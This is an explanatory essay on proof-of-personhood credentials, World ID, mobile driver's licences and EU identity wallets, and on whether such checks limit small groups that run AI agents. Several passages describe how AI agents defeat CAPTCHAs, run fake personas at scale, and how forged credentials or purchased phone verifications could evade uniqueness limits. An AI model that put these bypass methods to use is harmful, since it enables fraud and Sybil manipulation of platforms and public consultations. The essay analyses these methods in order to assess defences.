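# Proof of personhood and know-your-agent checks: can identity requirements restrain small groups that use autonomous AI?

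## What identity checks are meant to stop

An identity check is a requirement to prove something about who or what is acting before a service allows the action. For example, a bank clerk may ask for a passport, or a website may text a code to a phone before it opens an account. The spread of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing, buying or sending messages) has prompted two newer kinds. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real human who has not already enrolled. A know-your-agent check establishes which agent is acting, for which person or organisation, and what it is permitted to do.

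Proof of personhood and know-your-agent checks are both relevant to small groups, meaning a handful of people who use AI to act at the scale of a large organisation without its staff or money. Such a group may be running a shop, a campaign or a fraud. The checks matter most where a few people want to look like many or hide who they are.

### What AI supplies, and what it does not

Online deception used to require human labour, which was expensive. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, Harvard and Microsoft, argues that this expense limited the scale and quality of abuse, and that AI weakens that limit in two ways. AI output has become hard to tell from a person's, whether it is an opinion, a face on a video call or a sequence of clicks on a website. It has also become cheap, and anyone can download an open-weight model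 and run it with little outside monitoring.

In practice, agents give a group of five extra labor. They can write the posts, code the website, answer every reply and tailor the argument to each reader. They can also sustain schemes that take a long time. Adler and colleagues describe a scenario, which they call speculative, in which agents build up fraudulent personas to infiltrate the communities that manage vital open-source software. A human team attempting this would need a great deal of paid time.

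An AI agent has no body, so it cannot walk into a registry office. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) bases a voting scheme on a similar physical limit, that each person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. An agent is also not a legal person. It cannot sign a lease or own a company in its own name, so a human or an organisation has to be the legal party. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of a passport, but doing so does not add an entry to the passport office's records.

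Banks and similar firms must verify a customer's identity, usually from official documents, before opening an account. This duty, called know your customer (KYC), is meant to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing. The customer has to be a person or a registered organisation, so an agent does not qualify.

Adler and colleagues define the gap more narrowly, as AI's inability to pass as a person offline or to forge advanced cryptography. The cryptographic limit is less secure than the offline one, which rests on the fixed fact that each person has one body. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve efficiently in 2024, and someone could later find a way.

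If AI lets a small group produce writing, code and persuasion with almost no effort, the group is limited by what it must still get from the physical and legal world. Identity checks attract interest because they make some of those scarce things, such as a body or a passport, a condition of entry. Five people have only five bodies and five passports, but they can persuade or pay others to complete checks for them.

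### The Sybil attack

A Sybil attack means gaining influence in a system by posing as many separate participants. The standard account is *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper on peer-to-peer networks. These networks guard against faulty machines through redundancy, for example by keeping several copies of a file on machines assumed to be independent. Someone who presents one machine as hundreds defeats this precaution. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having roughly equal resources.

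Without an authority, the way to tell two participants from one is to demand something that one participant could not easily supply twice. On websites, this has mostly been human effort. In the epigraph to Douceur's paper, the media scholar Judith Donath gives "time and energy" as the limit on how many electronic personas one person can have. AI matters because a group with agents has plenty of both.

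A very large Sybil attack on a government took place before such agents existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster delivery. More than 22 million comments arrived, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. According to *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press report on the findings, an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents apiece. The firms that ran the campaign copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. Investigators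 could not trace another 1.6 million.

According to internal documents, the industry campaign aimed to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", so it relied on the number of comments. The fraud was fairly crude, which made it easier to catch, but a language model can now word every comment differently.

### Four questions a check can ask

An identity check can establish whether a user is human, whether that human is new to the site, which human it is, or who sent an agent. Each of these four checks stops different things. Suppose five people run 1,000 accounts on a discussion site. That number is realistic. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

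A check that only confirms a human is present stops accounts that run unattended. If the check happens only at sign-up, a group of five people can still open 1,000 accounts by hand. At two minutes per account, that takes each person less than seven hours. If the check is repeated at every login, someone has to be at the keyboard each time, and the group loses much of the benefit of using agents.

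If a site checks that each person signing up has not signed up before, a group of five people can open only five accounts. A personhood credential can prove this without the site learning anyone's name. The check does not limit what the group posts from those accounts, or stop agents from posting from them day and night.

Asking which human is behind an account gives the site a name, but that alone doesn't limit how many accounts a person can open. A site that accepts any genuine document and never compares one with another could end up with 1,000 accounts in five names. Having a name does let the site turn away somebody it has banned, and it lets a victim sue. That deters people who have something to lose and live within reach of a court, but it also takes away everyone else's anonymity. Ford objects that asking who someone is is the wrong approach for voting and online deliberation, because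 name, nationality and education are attributes that divide people, while "one person, one vote" needs only an assurance that each human counts once.

A know-your-agent check identifies who sent an agent, without assuming that a human is at the keyboard. The group may run its 1,000 agents openly, but the check ties them all to one principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, so the site can limit them to one vote in total. The site can also refuse an agent that falsely claims to represent a customer. The check does not work on an agent that passes for a human visitor.

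The 2017 comments show how much the choice of check matters. A limit of one comment per human would have reduced the Californian's 7.7 million comments to one. Checking that each name and address was genuine would have done little against the industry campaign, which used the names and addresses of real people. The commission would have needed proof that the person named on each comment had submitted it. Even that proof would not have revealed who was paying for the campaign. To find that out, the commission would have had to ask on whose behalf each comment was sent, which is closer to the question about agents.

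### Why the older tests lost force

Most websites have relied on simple proxies for these questions. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which sites use to check whether a visitor is human. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers moved to a different human skill each time programs mastered the last one. Distorted letters worked until neural networks could read them better than people, and grids of photographs worked until vision models could pick out objects in a busy scene. Designers then turned to puzzles that need some reasoning, but by early 2026 leading models solved one animal-picking puzzle every time and a harder one, Bingo, in 80 to 90% of attempts.

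The Bingo puzzle asks the visitor to swap two cells of a grid to complete a line. The agent takes a screenshot, converts the picture into a table, searches for a swap that works, and clicks the two cells. Any puzzle is vulnerable in the same way if it breaks down into short steps that the agent can check as it goes. Liu and colleagues call existing defences "merely speed bumps" for agents that can reason.

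That verdict is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues themselves designed 27 new types of puzzle. People solved nearly all of these puzzles while agents scored in single digits, partly because the designers had first filtered out types that models found easy. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on clean pages. When a correct answer counted only if the agent's movements also fitted the task, with a continuous drag, for example, or clicks that landed on the target, no agent exceeded 45%. On the eight types that allowed the comparison, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%.

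Reports conflict on whether newer models can solve CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, September 2026) reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped an agent described in one of Anthropic's own cybersecurity reports. According to *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images of shapes for so long that the challenge expired. Schneier also cites unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had beaten all 48 levels of a game made of such puzzles, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe.

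A puzzle that usually stops an agent may still not be enough to protect a site. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is about two at 45% and twenty at 5%. Twenty attempts would take a person an irritating quarter of an hour but are little burden to an agent, unless the site blocks visitors who keep failing. Liu and colleagues therefore treat even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and want it close to zero. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not stop five patient people from opening 1,000 accounts.

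Platforms ask for phone numbers to check whether a user is new, on the theory that few people own many numbers. That theory failed because a market in verifications emerged, not because of AI. SIM farms hold thousands of SIM cards, receive the confirmation codes and sell them, at an average of $0.26 per US verification in the year to July 2025, according to University of Cambridge researchers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from physical SIM cards, which platforms can hardly distinguish from an ordinary customer's. In October 2025, European police seized some 40,000 SIM cards from one network, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. AI has made each account more valuable because it can run the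 accounts itself, whereas somebody who bought 1,000 of them in 2015 still had to find people to do so.

Selfie checks identify a person by comparing a live face with the photograph on a document. They work only if the camera shows a real person in real time, and *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) notes that a convincing synthetic face now takes minutes to set up. In one widely reported case, the victim authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Services respond by asking the user to make a randomly chosen gesture, such as turning the head. In 108 live sessions, such challenges improved detection overall, but against one face-swapping program, asking people to cover part of the face worked less well than asking for no gesture. In Europe, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that most of the selfie-based age checks it examined could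 be fooled.

The current revision of *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, adds controls against forged media and against attacks that feed a false video stream into an identity check. NIST also lists threats that need no AI, such as an attacker who poses as an employer and collects a job applicant's documents.

Some defences don't check the visitor's identity. A site can charge for accounts, but Adler and colleagues point out that fees burden poorer users most and do not deter profitable abuse. It can also look for AI-written text, but this misses a thousand fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

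### Removing an option or pricing it

An identity check can restrain a small group by making a scheme impossible or more expensive. Suppose a group of five people wants to run 1,000 accounts on a site that allows one per person. The group needs 995 other people's identities. If it has no way to get them, it cannot pose as a thousand people. If other people will lend or sell theirs at a price *p* each, the scheme costs 995 × *p* more than it would without the check.

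Identity checks can stop some fraud just by making accounts more expensive. A fraud that earns two dollars per account is no longer profitable once an account costs three. But a group that wants to sway a consultation or an election has no such break-even point and will pay as long as it has money. Assessing proof of personhood and know-your-agent checks therefore means asking which options they take away from small groups, for how long, and which they only make more expensive.

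## Proof of personhood: one credential for each human

To limit each person to one account, a site must recognise people who have already signed up. It could collect and compare passport numbers, but then it would know everyone's name. A personhood credential is designed to enforce this limit without revealing names. Adler and colleagues define it as a digital credential certifying that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The issuer can be a government, company or non-profit, and it need not use biometrics.

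One of the definition's two requirements is a credential limit. The issuer aims to give each person only one credential, so it has to check every applicant against all the earlier ones. It must also let credentials expire or periodically ask holders to show that they are still the people who enrolled. Otherwise, someone could sell a credential once and the buyer could use it for years.

The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. Each holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and it stays the same whenever they use that service. Nobody must be able to match it with the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

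Cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and blockchain communities later coined the phrase "proof of personhood" for voting systems that count people instead of computing power or money. Estonia's national identity card also relies on strong cryptography, but it is meant to show which citizen is acting, while a personhood credential hides the person's identity. Sites can still track people in other ways, such as by recognising their browsers.

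### How a service refuses a second account

Suppose Ana wants a credential. The issuer first checks that she is a person and doesn't already have one, using an official document, a biometric measurement or the word of people it already trusts. Her phone then generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the phone. The issuer adds the matching public key to its list of valid keys, where Ana can have only one entry.

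If the issuer checked her passport, it can record that the passport number has been used without recording which public key went with it. That is enough to turn her away if she applies again. The issuer has to be careful with details such as the time of issue, since two records stamped with the same minute are easy to link.

Because the issuer keeps no link between Ana and her key, it cannot tell which key to cancel if she loses her phone. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes or hardware tokens, or simply short expiry dates. With a short expiry date, the lost credential soon stops working and Ana does not have to wait long for her next one.

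When Ana signs up for a discussion site, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a private key matching some public key on the issuer's list. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the list has ten million entries, the site learns only that she is one of ten million people.

So far the site could not tell Ana's second visit from a stranger's first. Her phone therefore also sends a number called a nullifier:

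*n* = *F*(*k*, *s*)

Here *k* is her private key, *s* is the name of the site, and *F* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The same key and site always give the same *n*, while a different site gives a result that looks unrelated. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that Ana calculated *n* this way, because otherwise she could send a new random number each time. The site stores every nullifier it accepts and refuses any repeat. Designers of electronic cash used the same method to stop people from spending a digital coin twice.

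Five people who want 1,000 accounts on this site can produce only five nullifiers, because a sixth attempt would repeat one of them. If the site bans one of the five, it can keep refusing that nullifier without learning whose it is. It can also allow each person more than one account, say three, by counting how often each credential has been used.

The limit depends on what *s* contains. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy task force of the Ethereum Foundation, gives the example of a service that allows each user one session per day. The service builds *s* from its identifier, the label "daily-session" and the date, so the nullifier changes at midnight. If two services used the same *s*, they could match their users. Making *s* too narrow would make the limit ineffective. For example, if the service used the current minute instead of the date, one person could start 1,440 sessions a day.

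### Why Adler and colleagues want several issuers

An issuer that gave out unlimited credentials would need very little personal data, since it would not have to check for duplicates, but no site could use those credentials to limit anyone. A single issuer for everybody would give the tightest limit, but it would hold a great deal of power, and anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or go without a credential.

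Adler and colleagues settle on several issuers, each allowing one credential per person. A site that accepts three of them can limit each person to three accounts. Five people could then have 15 accounts, which is still a nuisance but far fewer than 1,000. A site can tighten the limit by choosing issuers whose requirements few people can meet at once, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether an applicant has already used it. The paper also argues that people with only one credential lose more by selling it, so fewer would be sold.

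The arithmetic holds only if every accepted issuer is strict. If one of the three is careless or corrupt, a group can get all its credentials there, however careful the others are. A site that adds issuers to be inclusive therefore has to vet each one, and Adler and colleagues concede they have no perfect solution to this.

### Ways of checking that a person is new

Official documents are the obvious way to check for duplicates, but around 850 million people have none. Other methods avoid this problem but have different drawbacks.

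With vouching, people whom the issuer already trusts confirm that they know the applicant. This is good evidence that the applicant exists but weaker evidence that she doesn't already have a credential, because a person with two separate circles of friends can collect two sets of vouchers. Adler and colleagues think the most fraud-resistant versions may also need a biometric check, which many users of such systems wanted to avoid.

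Another approach, used by the blockchain project Idena, is to have everyone solve puzzles at the same time. If the session is only long enough to solve one set, one person cannot solve two. The limit holds only while software cannot solve the puzzles, which has been hard to ensure with CAPTCHAs.

In-person gatherings, sometimes called pseudonym parties, rely on the same physical limit as Ford's voting scheme, which is that nobody can be in two places at once. Everyone meets at set places at the same time, and each person leaves with one token. Nobody has to show a document or give a fingerprint. But participants have to turn up, repeatedly if the tokens expire, and trust the organisers at every other venue not to hand out extras.

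Biometrics ask less of people's time and reach nearly everyone, which explains why the largest attempt at a worldwide credential photographs eyes.

### How World ID works

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, makes the Orb, a football-sized camera that scans irises. According to notes that Dock, an identity company, published on a talk about the system, the designers chose irises because they are detailed and people don't leave traces of them everywhere, as they do with fingerprints. They built their own camera so that it could sign its output and be harder to tamper with than a phone.

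The Orb uses infrared and ordinary light to check that a live human is in front of it. It then photographs the eyes and converts the iris pattern into a code, which Annett, Keagle and Giordano describe as 12,800 digits long. Two photographs of the same eye never give identical codes, so the system counts the positions at which two codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance, and treats an unusually small distance as a match.

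The system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even tiny error rates matter. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons, then with 17.9 million people enrolled it would still reject about 1.8% of newcomers as duplicates. Speed is less of an obstacle. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives a capacity of 50 million comparisons per second, enough to check a newcomer against every member in under half a second if each member needed only one comparison.

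No one sees a complete code during the comparison. Using a technique called multi-party computation, the system splits each code into fragments that look like random numbers and gives them to separate organisations, which jointly calculate whether a new code matches an old one. The outside participants include the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Keeping the codes secret depends on these organisations not combining their fragments.

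Some levels of World ID do not require an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* described three levels in April 2026: a selfie, a government document and an iris scan. By October the company was calling them Proof of Presence, Proof of Attributes and Proof of Human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Proof of Presence is a quick phone check. Proof of Attributes confirms facts such as age or nationality from an official document. Only Proof of Human is meant to show that somebody is unique, and it still requires an Orb.

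For the document level, the phone reads data signed by the issuing state from the chip in a passport or identity card, and proves a single fact from it. This is safer than sending a picture of the document. The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026) mentions an FBI investigation into a dark web service that was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licences. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it wants, so "verified with World ID" can mean anything from an iris scan to a selfie, and a selfie check will not limit a group of five people to five accounts.

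A holder proves membership much as Ana did, with some additions. Since April 2026, a World ID has been an account that can work on several devices rather than just one, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The nullifier has to stay the same on all of them. World ID derives it from the account, the service and the action, with the help of a group of servers that jointly hold a secret key. The phone disguises its request, the servers apply their key to it, and the phone removes the disguise. The servers do not learn what they processed, and an outsider who knows an account's identifier cannot work out its nullifiers without the servers' key.

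The phone then produces one proof for the service. The proof shows that a recognised issuer signed the holder's credential, that the credential has not expired, and that the nullifier was computed correctly from the servers' answer.

### Size and uses

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios. This figure probably counts only people who had visited an Orb, since Biometric Update had reported over 17 million verified humans and nearly 40 million app users that February. A year earlier, the company's blockchain account on X claimed 26.1 million World ID holders, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of them had visited an Orb. If the April 2026 figure does count Orb visitors, their number grew by about 45% in a year.

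Only about 0.2% of the world's population has had an Orb scan so far. A large site that required one would lose nearly all its users, so for now it can only make the scan optional. A group with 1,000 fake accounts can then leave them unverified, as most people's accounts are. The credential starts to restrain the group only where the site gives verified accounts a benefit that other accounts don't get, such as more weight in a vote or a place in a queue.

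Some of World's partnerships work this way. Its Concert Kit lets artists reserve tickets for verified humans, so the number of people touts can recruit limits how many of these tickets they can buy. Tinder had tried World ID in Japan and was extending it to the United States so that users could show a real person was behind a profile. World also lets people authorize AI agents to use their proof of personhood.

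The financial firms that joined in October, Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting the system to keep out malicious bots and planned to keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, according to Jeff John Roberts's story in the Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's tools for banks combine credentials with liveness checks and verification of AI agents. On Zoom, the phone's camera checks a participant's face against the record from the Orb, and verified participants get a blue badge.

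Roberts writes that the badge shows that participants are human and are who they claim to be. A match with the Orb record shows that the person on the call is the one who enrolled. People enroll with the Orb without giving a name, so someone else, such as an employer, has to supply it. These uses could help against impersonation of a chief financial officer, but they do not test whether limiting each human to one credential restrains a group that wants to pose as many more people.

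### Objections to the scans and the payments

World collects data on people's irises, which, unlike a stolen password, cannot be changed. It has given new members a small amount of its cryptocurrency for taking part, which critics quoted by The Conversation call bribing people to hand over highly sensitive data. In February 2026 Biometric Update reported a digital rights activist's claim that World's success in Latin America rested on dubious grounds.

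Payments were part of World's protocol from the start. According to its white paper, in a copy kept by WorldDAO, the first version was a way to give each person tokens only once without learning anything more about them. About 94% of the people enrolled by April 2026 lived outside North America. That would fit the critics' view that the money matters most to poorer people, though the share also depends on where the company put its Orbs.

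Regulators have repeatedly intervened against World. Kenya suspended the project. In November 2025 Thailand's data protection authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and stop operating in the country, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. The Block reports that regulators in Spain, Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea, Hong Kong and the Philippines have also scrutinised the project. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some bans had already been overturned.

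Tools for Humanity says it does not hold the data people fear it holds. According to the company, the Orb deletes everything after the check, an encrypted copy goes to the user's own phone, and only fragments of the iris codes remain with the organisations that compare them. Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable", but the company's own page describes only "much of the Orb" as open-source.

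These answers deal with theft and spying better than with consent. Splitting the codes makes them harder to steal, but it does not address the concern that some people agreed to the scan because they needed money. The company also cannot do without the codes altogether, because the system needs some record of earlier irises to recognise a person who has already been scanned.

A regulator that requires World to delete iris codes may weaken the limit of one credential per person. If World erases a person's iris code, as the Thai order required, the next Orb scan will find no match and that person can enrol again. To stop them from holding two credentials, World would have to cancel the first, which requires a link between the iris and the credential that the privacy design is meant to avoid.

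Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* objects that one company distributes all the Orbs. World answers that it intends to eventually hand over both the devices and the issuing of IDs to others. It defends the iris scan by arguing that more than half the world's people lack an identity document that a machine can verify.

### Can AI appear in person?

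Adler and colleagues rest the scheme on two premises about AI. The offline one, that AI cannot pass as a person in the physical world, has held up in the sense that a language model has no iris for an Orb to scan, but it gives less protection than it first appears to.

In-person checks protect only the credentials that require them. A passport has this protection because its holder once appeared at an office, but that may have been nine years ago, and the chip does not show who is holding the passport now. A selfie taken at home lacks this protection, and synthetic faces already defeat some selfie checks.

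A service that relies on an Orb also has only the camera's signature as evidence that a real eye was scanned. Anyone who extracted a working Orb's signing key might be able to submit codes for irises that do not exist, and the duplicate check would pass them all as new. Worldcoin has published the device's schematics, which helps outsiders inspect the design, but Adler and colleagues point out that this does not fully settle whether the hardware is sound.

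The premise also covers enrolment and says little about use, since an agent can run Ana's account once she has her credential.

### Can AI break the cryptography?

The cryptographic premise is in more doubt than it was in 2024. How much this matters for World ID depends on the systems it uses. World ID's code documentation, *Crate world_id_primitives*, specifies EdDSA digital signatures on the Baby Jubjub elliptic curve. Its program for generating the uniqueness proof, *world_id_proof/proof.rs*, uses Groth16, a system for very short zero-knowledge proofs, on the BN254 curve. Groth16 depends on pairings, a mathematical operation that only certain curves allow.

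Both systems would fail if someone could efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem on these curves, which is to find the multiplier when given two points, one a multiple of the other. A large enough quantum computer could do it. Whether anyone can do it before such a computer exists, or by other means, is an open question.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that one of its internal models had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the main standards meant to resist quantum computers. The most important was a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expected the attack to improve. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that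 it remained confident in its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw no threat to the standards, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

World ID's uniqueness proof does not use a lattice scheme, so these results do not weaken it. They are relevant only to what World might replace it with.

On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of new findings that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discoveries. The agencies published no details. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate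 from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

There are hints that World ID's kind of cryptography is involved. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive US networks to look for algorithms it has not approved, and its examples include EdDSA and pairing-based cryptography. That alone proves little, because the agency usually recommends one algorithm of each kind, and leaving another off the list does not mean it is insecure (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

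In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He names P-256 and Curve25519, which secure much of the internet. Baby Jubjub and BN254 are about the same size, but he does not mention them, he calls his post a hasty reading between the lines, and an attack on one curve need not work on another. World ID has no known break, but we can no longer take for granted that AI cannot break state-of-the-art cryptography.

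A practical attack on these curves would do more damage than forged passports. An attacker could recover an issuer's signing key and create credentials for people who do not exist, each with its own nullifier, or forge Groth16 proofs and need no credential at all. Five people could then open 1,000 accounts without recruiting anyone, and each account would pass as a different person's. An attacker who obtained the servers' secret key could also calculate the nullifiers of any account whose identifier they could guess, and so track that account across sites.

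Whitehouse did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery, which he called "the domain of national security". For now, small groups can't exploit it either. That may change if the method is published, because turning a published attack into working software is the kind of task that agents do well.

World has part of a replacement in ProveKit, the toolkit behind its document proofs, which is intended to be secure against quantum computers. It relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves or lattices, and the security firm Least Authority has audited it, according to Unchained. Yet World told The Block that it was considering support for Groth16 in the next version, because blockchains can check those proofs cheaply. ProveKit also relies on the signature on a passport's chip, so it would accept a passport with a forged signature.

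Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms quickly now matters more than confidence in any one of them. An issuer of personhood credentials needs to switch before anyone can forge credentials with its key, because the forgeries would look exactly like real ones. An issuer that switches too late can tell them apart only if it kept a list of every credential it issued.

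## Mobile driver's licences and digital identity wallets

Governments have already checked the identity of most adults who drive, travel or pay tax, whereas World has to find people and photograph their eyes before it can give them a credential. Many governments now issue credentials that people can keep on their phones. American states issue mobile driver's licences, and the European Union is introducing digital identity wallets, which are phone apps that hold official credentials and show chosen facts from them. China runs a national network identity service. These systems could reach far more people than World's Orb, but most of them show only who somebody is, or a fact such as their age, not whether they already have an account.

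### How a mobile driver's licence works

The main standard for mobile driver's licences is ISO/IEC 18013-5 (2021). According to its abstract, it lets a shop or an airport obtain the licence data by machine, tie the licence to its holder, confirm who issued the data and check that nobody has altered them.

Suppose Ana's state gives her a mobile licence. Her phone generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in secure hardware, from which even Ana cannot copy it. The licensing agency takes each fact about her, such as her name, her photograph or "over 21: yes", and computes a digest:

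*d* = *H*(*r*, *label*, *value*)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. *r* is a random number, different for each fact. The agency puts the digests in a list, adds Ana's public key and an expiry date, and signs the whole list. Her phone receives the signed list along with the facts and their random numbers.

When a bar asks whether Ana is over 21 and she agrees to answer, her phone sends the signed list plus the value and random number for that one fact. The bar's reader checks the agency's signature, recomputes the digest and looks for it in the list. The bar can't work out the other facts from their digests. If the digests had been made without random numbers, the bar could find Ana's date of birth by hashing every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and seeing which one matched.

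Anyone who had copied Ana's list and facts could pass the checks so far, so her phone also uses its private key to authenticate data unique to this exchange. The reader checks the result against the public key in the agency's list. If the bar also asks for her photograph, its staff can compare it with her face.

The reader can do all this offline if it already has the agency's public key. The standard also allows the reader to fetch the data from the agency's systems, but then the agency learns that somebody is checking Ana's licence.

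A later part of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Personal identification*, covers add-on functions, including ways to present a licence to a website. Online presentation matters more than in-person checks for a group of five people with 1,000 accounts, because they never have to show a licence in person. A website usually has nobody to compare the photograph with the user's face, so the check depends on the assumption that the person who unlocked the phone is the phone's owner.

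These licences commonly use signatures on P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects are weak, so forgery is a risk here too. The agency has a record of everyone it has licensed, so anyone checking a licence could catch a forgery by asking the agency. But these checks would also tell the agency where real holders use their licences.

### What the European wallet adds

The EU's Regulation 2024/1183 entered into force on 20 May 2024 and requires each member state to offer citizens, residents and businesses at least one digital identity wallet, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. The wallets will link a national digital identity with proof of things such as diplomas, professional qualifications and bank accounts, according to *The European Digital Identity Framework* by the law firm Kennedys.

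The wallet can hold credentials in the mobile licence format and in a second format designed for the web. Both formats use digests, an issuer's signature and a key held by the user. The Regulation also requires companies that want data from wallets to register and declare what they intend to ask for, and the wallet shows users who is asking. The European Commission has an early version for age checks, built to the same specifications, which gives a website only a confirmation of age.

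Germany's digital wallet shows that the format of the data matters even when the cryptography works. Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reports that experts object to the government's choice of signed data. Anyone who obtains a signed record can verify that it is genuine. The country's electronic identity card sends data through a secure channel, so the recipient can trust the data but cannot prove to anyone else that it is genuine. If thieves copied a shop's signed records and sold them, the buyers could verify that the names and birth dates were real. They could not pass a wallet check without the victims' private keys, but they could use the details at any service with weaker checks.

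### What is available in late 2026

US airports are the main places that accept mobile licences. Early in 2026, the travel blog The Bulkhead Seat reproduced a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) list of 20 states and Puerto Rico, whose digital IDs were accepted at more than 250 airport security checkpoints. People elsewhere can create an Apple Digital ID from a US passport and use it at the same checkpoints, according to MacRumors (2026). Some apps, websites and businesses also accept digital IDs, but *Apple Wallet Digital ID Program Expands Again*, from Your Mileage May Vary, advises travellers to keep carrying the physical card. A website that required a licence on the TSA's list would exclude residents of the other 30 states.

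EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a digital identity wallet. The deadline falls 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by the Estonian state agency RIA. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three countries had provided one.

Even those three may not have fully met the requirement. The online tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* also counted three wallets in production on 26 October, those of Denmark, France and Italy, but listed them as still awaiting formal notification to the EU. Denmark's app could verify age and identity but lacked other required functions. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania had launched an app called ROWallet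 by early September, though the tracker still classed the country as a pilot.

A senior Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he now expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). One reason is that the European Commission had not finished the certification requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had not released a draft certification scheme for comment until April.

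Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *2027 geht es los* (2026) still gave that date on 3 December. At launch, the wallet will hold only the digital identity card. Leisegang reports that the federal security office planned to publish its technical requirements for the app at the end of 2026, days before the launch, and that the government might delay if risks remained.

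China's digital identity service is already running. Six government departments issued its rules in May 2025, and they took effect on 15 July, as Wang (2025) reported in *New measure to ensure online safety*. Each user receives an "internet certificate" and an "internet code", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable identity information. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression group, says enrolment under the 2024 draft required a national identity card and a face scan.

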